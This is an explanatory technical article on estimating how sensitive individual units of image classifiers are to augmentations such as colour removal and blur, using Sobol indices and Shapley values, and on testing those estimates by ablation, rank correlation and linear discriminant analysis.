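# Guided ablation as a test of unit sensitivity estimates, and what top-k predictions show about specificity

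## What is a unit's sensitivity, and why test an estimate of it?

Guided ablation is a way to test estimates of how strongly each part of a trained neural network reacts to a given change in the input, such as the loss of colour in a photograph. A researcher damages the parts with the highest estimates and records what happens to the network's predictions. If the estimates identify something that matters to the output, the damage should change the predictions in a way that fits the estimates. The estimates come from sensitivity analysis, a branch of statistics, while the idea of damaging parts of a system to learn what they do comes from neuroscience.

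Blood flow in one region of the visual cortex rises when a person looks at coloured shapes, while moving patterns activate another region. Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, asked whether parts of an artificial network specialise similarly. They used three standard image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18, with 732 training images and 50 validation images from each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They applied twelve augmentations (controlled changes such as blurring, rotating, erasing a rectangle or removing colour) to the images and estimated how much each one contributed to the variation inside each network. Then they altered the activity where the estimates were high to see whether the predictions changed accordingly.

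### Units, activations and checkpoints

All three classifiers are stacks of layers, and most of the early layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, one for each position, and the number is high where the local pattern matches the filter. Such a grid is a channel, and its numbers are activations. In symbols, channel *i* of a layer computes

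$$a_i = g\Big(\sum_j w_{ij} * x_j + b_i\Big)$$

where the $x_j$ are the channels coming in, the $w_{ij}$ are the learned filters, the asterisk stands for the sliding operation, $b_i$ is a constant, and $g$ is a simple nonlinear function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero.

A unit is one output channel of a layer, or one neuron where the layer has no spatial extent. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) allows any single-valued function of the input to count as a unit, including a weighted mixture of many neurons. Kharyuk and colleagues use the first, narrower definition.

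A checkpoint is a point in the network at which researchers record or alter activations. (Elsewhere in machine learning, the word usually means a copy of a network saved during training.) The checkpoint after the third of ResNet18's four convolutional stages, for example, has 256 units, each with a 14 by 14 grid of positions, so a single image produces 50,176 activations there. The last layer has 1,000 units, one for each class, and no grid. Since a convolutional unit may react to a change at some positions and not at others, its sensitivity is a grid of values, called a sensitivity map. One of those 256 ResNet18 units has a map with a clear spatial pattern for an augmentation that blurs an ellipse somewhere in the image.

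### How the scores rank the classes

The 1,000 numbers from the last layer are scores that rank the classes, and the class with the highest score is the network's prediction. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which that prediction is correct. The top-k predictions are the k highest-ranked classes, usually five, and top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct class is among the top five.

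Suppose a network given a photograph of a Siberian husky produces scores of 9.1 for malamute, 8.7 for husky, 6.0 for grey wolf, 5.2 for coyote and 4.9 for fox. The correct class has rank 2, so the image counts as an error for top-1 accuracy and a success for top-5 accuracy. Damage that pushed the husky down to rank 5 would leave both accuracies unchanged, but the change would be visible in the rank of the correct class. Damage that replaced the fox with a television, an unrelated class, would change neither the accuracies nor the husky's rank, so detecting it requires looking at the list of top five classes.

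Kharyuk and colleagues measured the accuracy of the undamaged networks on original images and on augmented ones. Some of their figures, in percent:

| Network | Top-1, original | Top-5, original | Top-1, colour removed | Top-1, mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.31 | 78.95 | 33.95 | 56.22 |
| VGG11 | 68.88 | 88.54 | 54.97 | 68.79 |
| ResNet18 | 69.67 | 89.00 | 55.89 | 69.62 |

For roughly one image in five, ResNet18 ranks the correct class second to fifth. Removing colour lowers top-1 accuracy by 22 points for AlexNet and about 14 for the other two networks, whereas mirroring the image doesn't lower any network's accuracy by even a tenth of a point. These figures describe each network as a whole, so they don't show which units are responsible for the loss.

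### Sensitivity, and three properties that resemble it

A unit's sensitivity to a variable is the share of its activation variance that an analyst attributes to that variable when several variables change at once. In the 2025 study, the variables are the augmentations, their order, the image's class and the data partition (training or validation). Two established techniques, Sobol indices and Shapley values, divide the variance among them.

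Sensitivity is a share of the total variation in a unit's activation, so it does not depend on the size of that total. Colour can account for nearly all the variation in a unit whose activation barely varies. The distinction matters because, as *Beyond topography* (2025) notes, researchers often treat high variance or entropy as a sign that a unit is important. Kharyuk and colleagues found no connection between the units most sensitive to a single augmentation and the units with the highest variance.

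Neither a unit's variance nor its sensitivity shows whether the unit affects the output. For example, a network with two hidden units might classify images as tigers or horses. Unit A measures colourfulness and gives 10 for a colour photograph and 0 for a grey one. Unit B detects stripes and gives 1 for a tiger and 0 for a horse. The score for "horse" is always 2, and the score for "tiger" is 4 × B + 0 × A. Half the test images show tigers, and half the images of each animal are grey. Unit A has a variance of 25, all of it due to colour, so its sensitivity to colour removal is 1, the maximum. But setting unit A to zero for every image changes no score, because the next layer multiplies it by zero. Unit B has a variance of only 0.25 and a sensitivity of 0, but setting it to zero makes the network classify every tiger as a horse, which halves the accuracy.

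The same two units separate the other properties. Selectivity is how much more a unit responds to one class than to others. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) measures it with an index borrowed from neuroscience,

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation for the class that excites it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean over all other classes. Unit B scores 1 and unit A scores 0. Selectivity also differs from sensitivity to the class variable. A unit with a different typical level for each of the 1,000 classes could owe most of its variance to class and still have a low index, because no class stands out.

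Information is decodable if a separate classifier can read it from the activations. A classifier could tell from unit A, without error, whether a photograph has colour, even though the network doesn't use that information. A unit is causally important if changing its activation changes the output, and here only unit B is. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference in terms from the study of vision. A unit's receptive field is its sensitivity to the input, and its projective field is its effect on the output. Recording activations reveals only the receptive field.

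A weight of exactly zero is artificial, but the properties can also differ in trained networks. The most relevant evidence on variance shares comes from Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained small networks on strings of 32 binary inputs to report two features, an easy one (the value of a single input) and a hard one (whether the sum of four other inputs is odd). Each feature had its own output, and the networks learned to report both perfectly on new data, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap without closing it. Ranking the features by variance share would therefore have put the easy one far above the hard one, even though both mattered equally to the networks' outputs.

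Decodability can overstate or understate how much activations affect a network's output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count black shapes on a grid, then copied activations from its run on one image into its run on another. In the middle layers, copying a single shape's activations from a two-shape image could change the answer for a one-shape image from 1 to 2, even though a simple classifier was poor at recovering the count from those activations. In the final layers, the classifier was right more than 90 percent of the time, but copying a single shape's activations no longer changed the answer.

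The evidence on selectivity is more contested. The 2018 work on single directions found that highly selective units were no more important to overall accuracy than unselective ones. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replied that removing a highly selective unit can cause a large drop in accuracy on one class. According to *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), selectivity has a real but weak correlation, about 0.22 in magnitude, with the largest accuracy drop that removing a unit causes in any one class.

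The mirrored images in the table may be another such case. Kharyuk and colleagues report structured patterns of sensitivity to mirroring in the Shapley values, although mirroring hardly changes accuracy. The stable accuracy makes it hard to assume that high sensitivity inside a network must affect its output. It does not prove that the output is unaffected, however, since gains on some images could be cancelling losses on others.

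### Ablation and the logic of the test

Ablation means replacing an activation with zero, or with another fixed or resampled value, and letting the rest of the network compute as before. The idea comes from brain research, where scientists damage tissue in a controlled way and observe which abilities suffer. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) applied this approach to trained classifiers in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*. Kharyuk and colleagues compare their procedure to reversible brain damage, like the temporary effect of an injected drug.

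Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the effect of an ablation a simple form:

$$s(S, x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{S \leftarrow \tilde h}))$$

Here $f(x)$ is the output for image $x$, $S$ is the set of damaged parts, $\tilde h$ is the replacement value, and $M$ is the researcher's chosen measure of performance. The choice of $M$ matters because removals differ in which classes they affect as well as in how much damage they do. Meyes and colleagues removed units one at a time from a small network that recognised handwritten digits with 94.6 percent accuracy. Removing one unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 points and ruined recognition of four of the ten digits. Removing another lowered it by 11.6 points, mostly through errors on the digit 1, and removing a third lowered it by only 1.4. Removing a fourth lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy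 on the digit 5 by 5.7.

If units with high estimates of sensitivity to colour removal are responsible for the network's response to colour, damaging them should change its predictions more than damaging similar units with low estimates. The damage should also affect predictions for grey images more than for rotated ones. Kharyuk and colleagues base their test on a similar assumption, that when the damage and the augmentation involve the same variable, the results should differ more from those of damaged networks on unaltered images.

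Strictly, a variance share implies neither of these things. It describes activations, and one could check it by recomputing it on fresh images. Ablation tests the further claim that the network's reaction to colour reaches the output through the marked activations. That claim needs its own test because a sensitivity estimate can be perfectly accurate even when removing the unit has no effect, as with unit A.

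The test checks whether what an estimate implies about a network agrees with what the network does when someone alters it. This agreement is usually called faithfulness. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, contrast it with plausibility, which is only agreement with human intuition. A map that highlights what a person would expect is plausible but may still be unfaithful. They also note that if two parts do the same job, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both does great harm. An ablation that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that a unit is idle.

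### Measuring agreement by rank

Comparing estimates with effects calls for a measure of agreement, and the most common one in this work is the Spearman rank correlation. It replaces each value by its rank and asks how well the two sets of ranks match. For *n* pairs without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of pair *i*. The result is 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

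Spearman's ρ is calculated only from ranks, so a high value is compatible with damage of almost any size. For example, suppose five units have sensitivities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. If removing them lowers accuracy by 40, 3, 2, 1 and 0.5 points respectively, ρ is 1. If the drops are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, ρ is also 1. Swapping the first two drops reduces ρ to 0.9 in both cases, although those drops differ by 37 points in the first case and 1 point in the second. Kharyuk and colleagues, who use the measure on both their sensitivities and the results of the damage, accurately describe it as an indicator of monotonic relationships.

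Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, show how to use a rank correlation and ablation together. They split the activations of a language model into 16,384 features and ranked these in two ways, by their alignment with a classifier that reads truth from the activations and by how strongly the model's True-or-False answer responds to a small change in each. The Spearman correlation between the rankings was 0.10, and the two lists of the top 100 had 12 features in common. These results show that the rankings disagree, but not which one to trust. In the ablations, removing features that ranked high on both lists reversed between 13 and 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only on the classifier's list reversed 6 percent, and removing a random set, as a control, reversed 1 percent.

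## How are unit sensitivities estimated?

To find how much of a unit's variation comes from the loss of colour, an analyst varies colour and several other factors at random, records the unit's activation each time, and divides the variance of the activations among the factors. The best-known method for dividing it is named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. *Ilya M. Sobol’ (1926–2025)* (Razavi, Panigrahi and Abbasnezhad, 2026) connects his work with recent attempts to explain AI systems.

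Physicists and economists used Sobol sensitivity analysis long before anyone applied it to image classifiers. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, masked the regions of a photograph by random amounts and estimated how much of the variance in a network's score came from each region. Kharyuk and colleagues instead vary whole augmentations and estimate how much of the variance in an activation inside the network comes from each one.

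### Splitting a variance into parts

Let *f* be the activation of one unit at one position, and let it depend on variables $x_1, \dots, x_d$, which for now are independent of each other. The calculation starts from the overall average of *f*, written $f_0$. Next, the analyst holds one variable $x_i$ at a fixed value and averages over all the others. The difference between this average and $f_0$ is the main effect of $x_i$, written $f_i(x_i)$. Holding two variables fixed gives another average, and whatever the two main effects and $f_0$ don't account for is the interaction $f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$. Continuing in this way up to all *d* variables gives

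$$f = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots$$

When the variables are independent, these terms are uncorrelated, so their variances simply add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \sum_i V_i + \sum_{i<j} V_{ij} + \dots$$

For example, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let $f = 2x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$. There are four equally likely cases:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $f$ |
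|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 5 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −3 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 |

The average of *f* is 0 and the average of its square is (25 + 1 + 9 + 1)/4 = 9, so the variance is 9. When $x_1$ is +1, *f* averages 2, and when $x_1$ is −1, it averages −2. The main effect of $x_1$ is therefore $2x_1$, which has a variance of 4. The same steps give $x_2$ a main effect with a variance of 1. The remaining term, $2x_1x_2$, is the interaction, with a variance of 4.

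### Sobol indices and Shapley effects

The 4 and the 1 each clearly come from one variable, but the interaction comes from both. The measures in the 2025 study differ in how they account for the interaction.

The first-order Sobol index leaves it out. It is the variance of the main effect as a share of the total:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[f \mid x_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

In the example, the first-order indices are 4/9 for $x_1$ and 1/9 for $x_2$. They add up to 5/9, and the remaining 4/9 comes from the interaction. A first-order index can therefore miss much of a variable's influence. If *f* were $x_1x_2$, both indices would be 0, even though the two variables together determine *f* completely.

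The total Sobol index counts every interaction in full for each variable that takes part in it. Writing $x_{\sim i}$ for all the variables except $x_i$,

$$S_i^T = \frac{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid x_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

The numerator of the total index is the average variance that remains when everything except $x_i$ is fixed. With $x_2$ fixed at +1, *f* is 5 or −3, so its variance is 16. With $x_2$ fixed at −1, *f* is always −1, so its variance is 0. The average is 8, so the total index of $x_1$ is 8/9. For $x_2$ it is 5/9. The two indices sum to 13/9, which is more than 1 because both include the interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$.

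The Shapley effect divides the interaction. It comes from a rule in game theory for sharing out the winnings of a team, with the variables as players and explained variance as the winnings. If $c(\alpha) = \mathrm{Var}(E[f \mid x_\alpha])$ is the variance that a set of variables $\alpha$ explains, and $D$ is the set of all *d* variables, the effect of $x_i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{\alpha \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|\alpha|!\,(d - |\alpha| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[c(\alpha \cup \{i\}) - c(\alpha)\big]$$

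To calculate Shapley shares, we add the variables one at a time, credit each with the variance it adds, and average those credits over all possible orders. If $x_1$ comes first, it adds 4 and $x_2$ then adds 5. If $x_2$ comes first, it adds 1 and $x_1$ then adds 8. The averages are 6 for $x_1$ and 3 for $x_2$, so their shares of the total variance of 9 are 6/9 and 3/9, which sum to 1.

Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) describe the pattern behind these numbers in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*. When inputs are independent, Shapley effects divide an interaction's variance equally among its variables, so a variable's Shapley effect always lies between its first-order and total indices.

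| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 4/9 | 1/9 | 4.0 |
| Shapley share | 6/9 | 3/9 | 2.0 |
| Total index | 8/9 | 5/9 | 1.6 |

The total indices separate the variables least because both contain the same 4/9. A stronger interaction brings them even closer. If the last term of *f* were $10x_1x_2$, the variance would be 105, the total indices would be 0.99 and 0.96, and the Shapley shares would be 0.51 and 0.49. Only the first-order indices would keep their ratio of 4 to 1, but they would be only about 0.04 and 0.01, and so harder to estimate accurately.

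Such interactions are common in image classifiers. In one of Fel and colleagues' examples, the tips of a lynx's ears affect the network's score only when an eye is also visible. Kharyuk and colleagues found that interactions mixed the effects of different variables in their sensitivity maps. When they applied an elliptical blur together with six other augmentations, the blurred patch also appeared in the total-index maps of all the other variables. They left total indices out of their single-class analysis because of this weaker specificity. Total indices also did worse in most of the masking tests.

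### What Kharyuk and colleagues varied

They divided their twelve augmentations into a set of five and a set of seven, and analysed the sets separately.

| Set | Augmentation | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Erasing a rectangle | Centre, scale factor (0.02 to 0.33), proportions |
| 1 | Sharpening | On or off, always by a factor of 1.5 |
| 1 | Rolling (shifting all pixels) | Shift of up to a fifth of the width and height |
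| 1 | Removing colour | On or off |
| 1 | Gaussian blur | Blur width, 0.1 to 2 |
| 2 | Brightness | Factor, 0.1 to 2.5 |
| 2 | Contrast | Factor, 0.01 to 3.5 |
| 2 | Saturation | Factor, 0.01 to 3.5 |
| 2 | Hue | Shift, −0.5 to 0.5 |
| 2 | Mirroring | On or off |
| 2 | Rotation | −10 to 10 degrees |
| 2 | Blurring an ellipse | Centre, tilt, semi-axes of 10 to 32 pixels |

Three more variables bring the first set to eight sensitivity variables and the second to ten. One is the image's class, out of 1,000, and another is whether the image comes from the training or the validation images, with equal chance. The third is the order of the augmentations, which matters because erasing a rectangle and then rotating the image gives a different picture from rotating first. Five augmentations have 120 possible orders and seven have 5,040.

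For the Sobol indices, Kharyuk and colleagues applied all the augmentations in a set to every image, one after another, with random parameters. Only augmentations without parameters, such as mirroring, could be switched on or off. All the variables are independent under this scheme, so the decomposition above holds.

To estimate sensitivities, the program draws two complete random settings, A and B, and then makes hybrids by swapping one variable at a time, for example setting A with only its rectangle taken from B. If a unit's activation differs greatly between A and this hybrid, the rectangle caused the difference, since nothing else changed. Half the average squared difference estimates the numerator of the total index. With *d* variables there are *d* hybrids in each direction plus the two originals, or 2*d* + 2 runs of the network. For the first set that makes 18 runs, and the program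 repeated the procedure 131,072 times on AlexNet, which gives about 2.36 million samples. Each run gives a value for every activation in the network, so the same samples can be used for all of them.

| Network | Activations recorded | Sobol samples, set 1 | Sobol samples, set 2 | Shapley samples, set 1 | Shapley samples, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 205,672 | 2,359,296 | 2,883,584 | 3,932,160 | 5,242,880 |
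| VGG11 | 1,539,560 | 589,824 | 720,896 | 491,520 | 655,360 |
| ResNet18 | 553,448 | 2,359,296 | 2,883,584 | 1,966,080 | 2,621,440 |

VGG11 has by far the most activations and received the fewest samples, about 590,000 for its Sobol indices on the first set.

### Why switches call for Shapley values

Applying seven augmentations to the same photograph can produce an image that no longer resembles those the network learned from. Kharyuk and colleagues therefore also used a scheme that turns each augmentation on or off at random, so many images receive only some of the changes. For each augmentation, the scheme uses a random number between 0 and 1 to determine whether to apply it. When an augmentation is off, its parameters take values that leave the image unchanged.

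The drawback is that a switch and its parameters are no longer independent. When the rotation switch is off, the angle is exactly 0, so an angle of 7 degrees means the switch is on. Suppose half the images are rotated, and a unit gives 1 for those and 0 for the rest. The switch alone explains all of the unit's variance, and so does the angle, so both have a first-order index of 1. But once either is known, the other adds nothing, so both have a total index of 0. The total index is supposed to include main effects plus interactions, so it should never be smaller than the first-order index. The Shapley rule still works here and gives each variable one half. It needs only the variance that each set of variables explains, and its shares always add up to the total. Bennett's *ShapleyX* also lists interdependent inputs among the conditions that traditional sensitivity analysis handles poorly.

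This is why Kharyuk and colleagues used Shapley values for the switched images. They could also have treated each switch and its parameters as a single variable and computed Sobol indices for these combined variables. The combined variables would be independent because the dependence exists only within an augmentation. For example, the rotation switch carries no information about the blur.

The sample counts imply that the Shapley calculation treated each piece separately. The first set has 15 pieces: seven parameters, five switches, and the variables for class, partition and order. The second set has 20. Kharyuk and colleagues then combined the pieces that belong to the same augmentation. If they did so by adding the shares, augmentations with many parameters have an advantage. For example, if an interaction between mirroring and two parameters of the elliptical blur is split equally among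 the three pieces, the blur gets two thirds and mirroring gets one third. If it were split between the two augmentations instead, each would get half. The elliptical blur has six pieces and mirroring has one, so comparing their Shapley shares directly is risky.

Fifteen variables can be ordered in about 1.3 trillion ways, far too many to try them all, so the calculation used a random sample of 256 orders for AlexNet and ResNet18, and 128 for VGG11.

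### What the sensitivity maps look like

Units deep in all three networks are still sensitive to simple changes, although one would expect the later layers, which are closer to the class decision, to discard information such as blur and colour. Kharyuk and colleagues found units in these layers with high sensitivity to a single augmentation, including one in AlexNet's third convolutional layer that reacts to colour removal and one at VGG11's last convolutional checkpoint that reacts to erasing. In some cases sensitivity even rose with depth.

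Overall, however, the first-order index for the class variable grows towards the output, and the contribution of the augmentations shrinks. Training a classifier should produce this shift, because the final scores have to differ between classes and should stay the same when the image is blurred. The shift is also a modest check on the method, since estimates without it would be hard to believe.

Colour removal and hue changes strongly affected the activations of all three networks, and both also cause large losses of accuracy. Some of the units sensitive to colour removal were also sensitive to saturation, which makes sense because a grey image has zero saturation. Colour removal and saturation belong to different sets of augmentations, so this agreement comes from separate runs.

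High variance does not identify the most sensitive units, but variance also tends to be larger in units with large activations. Kharyuk and colleagues therefore also tried the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean), which did not identify the most sensitive units either. In the AlexNet unit just mentioned, higher sensitivity to colour removal went with a lower coefficient of variation, while higher sensitivity to saturation went with a higher one. The VGG11 unit's strong sensitivity to erasing was not visible in its coefficient of variation.

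A coefficient well above zero does not show that a unit takes part in the network's computation. The colourfulness unit in the earlier tiger-and-horse example has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, so its coefficient is 1, but the network does not use it at all. They therefore go too far in suggesting that most units take part because most coefficients are well above zero.

The results for order and partition are harder to interpret. The order of the augmentations has low first-order indices and low Shapley values but high total indices, so it seems to act mostly through interactions. The choice between training and validation images has noticeable Shapley values but does not appear in the first-order indices or the interactions between pairs of variables. Kharyuk and colleagues conclude that this choice affects the networks in a "higher-level sense". But no photograph belongs to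 both partitions, so switching partitions always replaces the photograph, and part of this sensitivity may just reflect the difference between two pictures of the same kind of dog.

### What the estimates depend on

A unit's sensitivity depends on the experiment as well as on the unit. In the worked example, if $x_1$ took the values +2 and −2 instead of +1 and −1, the formula for *f* would be the same, but the variance would rise to 33 and the first-order index of $x_2$ would fall from 0.11 to 0.03. Similarly, letting images rotate by up to 45 degrees instead of 10 would probably raise the share for rotation and lower the others.

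The estimated sensitivity to an augmentation that is either on or off also depends on how often it is applied. If removing colour changes an activation by a fixed amount δ, it contributes a variance of δ²/4 when half the images lose their colour, but only 0.09δ² when one in ten does. Kharyuk and colleagues do not state the thresholds that set these frequencies for the switched images. Because the Sobol indices and the Shapley values come from different mixtures of images, a gap between them need not be due to interactions. A Shapley effect is guaranteed to lie between the first-order and total indices only when all three are computed for the same mixture.

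The ranges also affect the shape of the maps. The centre of the blurred ellipse is at most 32 pixels from the middle of the image in either direction, and the ellipse extends at most 32 pixels further, so on images 224 pixels wide the blur can reach only the central 128 pixels. Because the edges were never blurred, a blob in the middle of a sensitivity map, such as the one in ResNet18's third stage, shows that the unit reacts locally to blur, but not that it is more sensitive to the centre of an image than to its edges.

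The program is equally likely to pick a photograph from the training images as from the much smaller group of validation images. If it chooses evenly within each group, any one validation image appears almost 15 times as often as any one training image, so a few odd pictures among a class's 50 validation images could have a visible influence. No variable represents the individual photograph, so some of the listed variables must absorb the part of a unit's variance that comes from differences between pictures of the same class.

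Finally, all of these numbers are estimates from a limited sample. Kharyuk and colleagues report no confidence intervals or standard errors for them, and only advise caution because of the "approximate nature of the results". As a rough guide, the error of plain random sampling shrinks with the square root of the number of repetitions, which suggests errors of around 0.003 for AlexNet's and ResNet18's first-order indices and 0.006 for VGG11's. Errors that small should not hide broad trends, such as the growth of class sensitivity with depth. They matter more in the final layer, where many of the highest first-order values in AlexNet and ResNet18 are only 0.01 to 0.03. Among 1,000 scores with errors of around 0.003, the largest error would be about 0.01.

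VGG11's values raise a different concern. Its highest first-order index in the final layer is larger than those of both other networks for all twelve augmentations, and its highest Shapley value is larger for eleven of them. Yet AlexNet loses at least as much accuracy as VGG11 under every augmentation except rotation. Mirroring alone is estimated to account for 16 percent of the variance in one of VGG11's final scores, but it hardly affects the network's accuracy. VGG11 also has the fewest samples, and the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high, but an error of 0.006 is much too small to produce an index of 0.16. Either a few of VGG11's scores really are this sensitive, or the true errors are far larger than simple sampling theory suggests.

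Repeating the estimates with fresh random settings would help settle the matter. This is feasible because the study's public archive, *Data for "Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks"* (2025), contains the networks, the sensitivity values and the parameters of the sampled images. An estimator can also be tested on a problem with a known answer. Aggarwal, Cogan and Periwal (2026) did this in *SensX* for a related method that changes inputs step by step. On artificial data where they knew which features mattered for each input, the method identified the top two with 95 percent accuracy, compared with 58 percent for the best variant of two established methods. Kharyuk and colleagues had no known answers for the units of AlexNet.

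## What do rank correlations and linear discriminants show about sensitivity maps?

A checkpoint with 256 units and eight sensitivity variables yields 2,048 sensitivity maps, too many to compare by eye, so Kharyuk and colleagues summarised them in two ways. They used rank correlations to test whether the units most sensitive to one variable are also the most sensitive to another, and they trained a simple classifier to name the variable from the map alone. Both analyses can show that maps differ, but they can't show that the network relies on the units with high values, because neither uses the network's output.

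### Which sensitivities go together

Kharyuk and colleagues computed each correlation across the units of a checkpoint. For example, Spearman's ρ for colour removal and saturation is near 1 if the units that react most to colour removal also react most to saturation. At convolutional checkpoints, they averaged the results over grid positions, so these correlations don't show where in the image a unit is sensitive.

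The clearest correlations are between sensitivity to colour removal and sensitivity to saturation and hue, and they are strong in both the first-order indices and the Shapley values. The correlation with saturation is stronger than the one with hue at the early checkpoints, but weaker deeper in the network. Both fade to zero towards the last pooling checkpoint, where AlexNet is the exception. Sensitivities to hue and saturation also correlate with each other, but this correlation fades quickly.

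The estimates for colour removal come from a different run than those for hue and saturation, so random errors are unlikely to explain these correlations. The shift from saturation to hue may mean that early units react to how colourful a patch is and later units to which colour it has. But the correlation with saturation could also fall because the deeper units' sensitivities to saturation are so small that their order is mostly noise.

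The Shapley values show weaker positive correlations among mirroring, rolling and rotation, which all move pixels, and between brightness and colour removal. In the total indices, erasing differs from the other augmentations at several early checkpoints. Some of the weaker correlations could be due to chance. AlexNet's first checkpoint has 64 units, and with that many, ρ between two unrelated quantities has a standard deviation of about 0.13, so values between −0.25 and 0.25 are unremarkable. The twelve augmentations form 66 pairs, and about three of these would fall outside that range by chance.

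Within each set of augmentations, the correlations become more similar with depth. Kharyuk and colleagues describe this as a smoothing of the variables' impact, but arithmetic could partly explain it. Shapley shares add up to 1, so a larger share for the class variable leaves less for the others. Suppose class accounts for 80 percent of the variance in one deep unit and 40 percent in another, and the remaining variables split the rest equally in both. Every augmentation then has a larger share in the second unit than in the first. Across many such units, the augmentations' shares would all correlate positively, even though each unit is equally sensitive to every augmentation.

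Kharyuk and colleagues also cut single blocks out of AlexNet and ResNet18 and fed images directly into them. They split each image into hue, saturation and value (roughly, brightness), repeated one of these channels until it filled the block's inputs, and re-estimated the sensitivities of hand-picked, highly sensitive units. Then they compared the pattern of correlations in each isolated block with the patterns in the intact network. The isolated blocks matched the intact network at many depths and did not match best at their own positions, which they should have done if each layer had its own pattern.

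They take this as a sign that relative sensitivity to augmentations carries through all of a network's convolutional layers. It could also mean that the correlations depend more on the augmentations than on the layers. Removing colour is the extreme case of reducing saturation, so almost any layer that receives colour should react similarly to both. Repeating the analysis on an untrained network would help separate the two explanations, because any correlations found there could not come from learning.

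Kharyuk and colleagues also correlated sensitivity with the coefficient of variation, this time separately at each position. The resulting maps have patches of positive and negative correlation, which they compare to the excitatory and inhibitory regions of a biological neuron's receptive field. The comparison is loose because excitation means that a stimulus raises a neuron's activity, and a coefficient of variation doesn't show whether activity went up or down. A positive patch means that the variable in question tends to account for more of the variation in units with higher relative variation at that position.

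### Naming a variable from its map

Linear discriminant analysis, or LDA, sorts examples into known categories using weighted sums of their features. Ronald Fisher formulated it in 1936, according to *Linear Discriminant Analysis*, a tutorial that describes its goal as a projection in which the categories separate well. The method treats each category as a cloud of points around a mean and assumes that all the clouds have the same shape. If $\mu_k$ is the mean of category *k*, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix that all categories share, and $\pi_k$ the proportion of examples in category *k*, then a new example *x* receives the score

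$$\delta_k(x) = x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu_k^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu_k + \log \pi_k$$

and goes to the category with the highest score. The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ reduces the weight of features that vary a lot within every category.

For example, suppose maps have only two positions, centre and edge. Erasing maps average 0.3 at the centre and 0.2 at the edge, and rolling maps average 0.1 and 0.4. Within each category, the two positions vary independently, with a variance of 0.01 at the centre and 0.04 at the edge. A new map with 0.25 at the centre and 0.45 at the edge is closer to the rolling average in plain distance. But edge values vary more within each category, so LDA gives the centre a weight of 0.2/0.01 = 20 and the edge a weight of −0.2/0.04 = −5. The new map scores 20 × 0.25 − 5 × 0.45 = 2.75. LDA assigns it to erasing because this is above 2.5, the score of the point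 halfway between the two averages.

Kharyuk and colleagues trained the classifier to identify which sensitivity variable a map belongs to, such as erasing, blur or the class variable, using the sensitivity at each position as a feature. At AlexNet's second checkpoint, each map has 169 values. They split the units of a checkpoint into five groups, trained the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, using each group as the test group once. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the confusion matrices, which show how often the classifier mistook each variable for each of the others. Repeating the procedure makes the results depend less on how the units were split, but it doesn't add new units.

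Since they split units rather than maps, all the maps of one unit should land on the same side of a split. This is cleaner because maps of the same unit can resemble each other, as when a blurred ellipse leaves a blob in the maps of several variables. Splitting by map would not obviously have inflated the accuracy, though. Each unit has only one map per variable, so any similar map of the same unit in the training set would have had a different label from the test map.

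Each variable contributes one map per unit, so guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time with the eight variables in the first set and 10 percent with the ten in the second. A classifier can beat chance overall without being able to identify most of the variables. For example, one that recognised every map of the class variable in the first set and guessed among the other seven variables for the remaining maps would be right 25 percent of the time, twice the chance level.

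The variables separate well at the first checkpoint of all three networks. They separate less well with depth, though erasing remains recognisable longest, even at the deepest checkpoints. Class becomes easier to recognise near the output. It accounts for a growing share of the variance there, so a high overall level could be enough to identify its maps, even without a distinctive spatial pattern.

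LDA's mistakes also fit what the variables do to an image. On the Shapley values, it confuses class with partition, and changing either one replaces the photograph. It confuses the colour augmentations of the second set with each other. It mistakes the order of the augmentations for almost every other variable, especially sharpening. Order and sharpening both have low Shapley values, so LDA may be comparing maps that are nearly blank.

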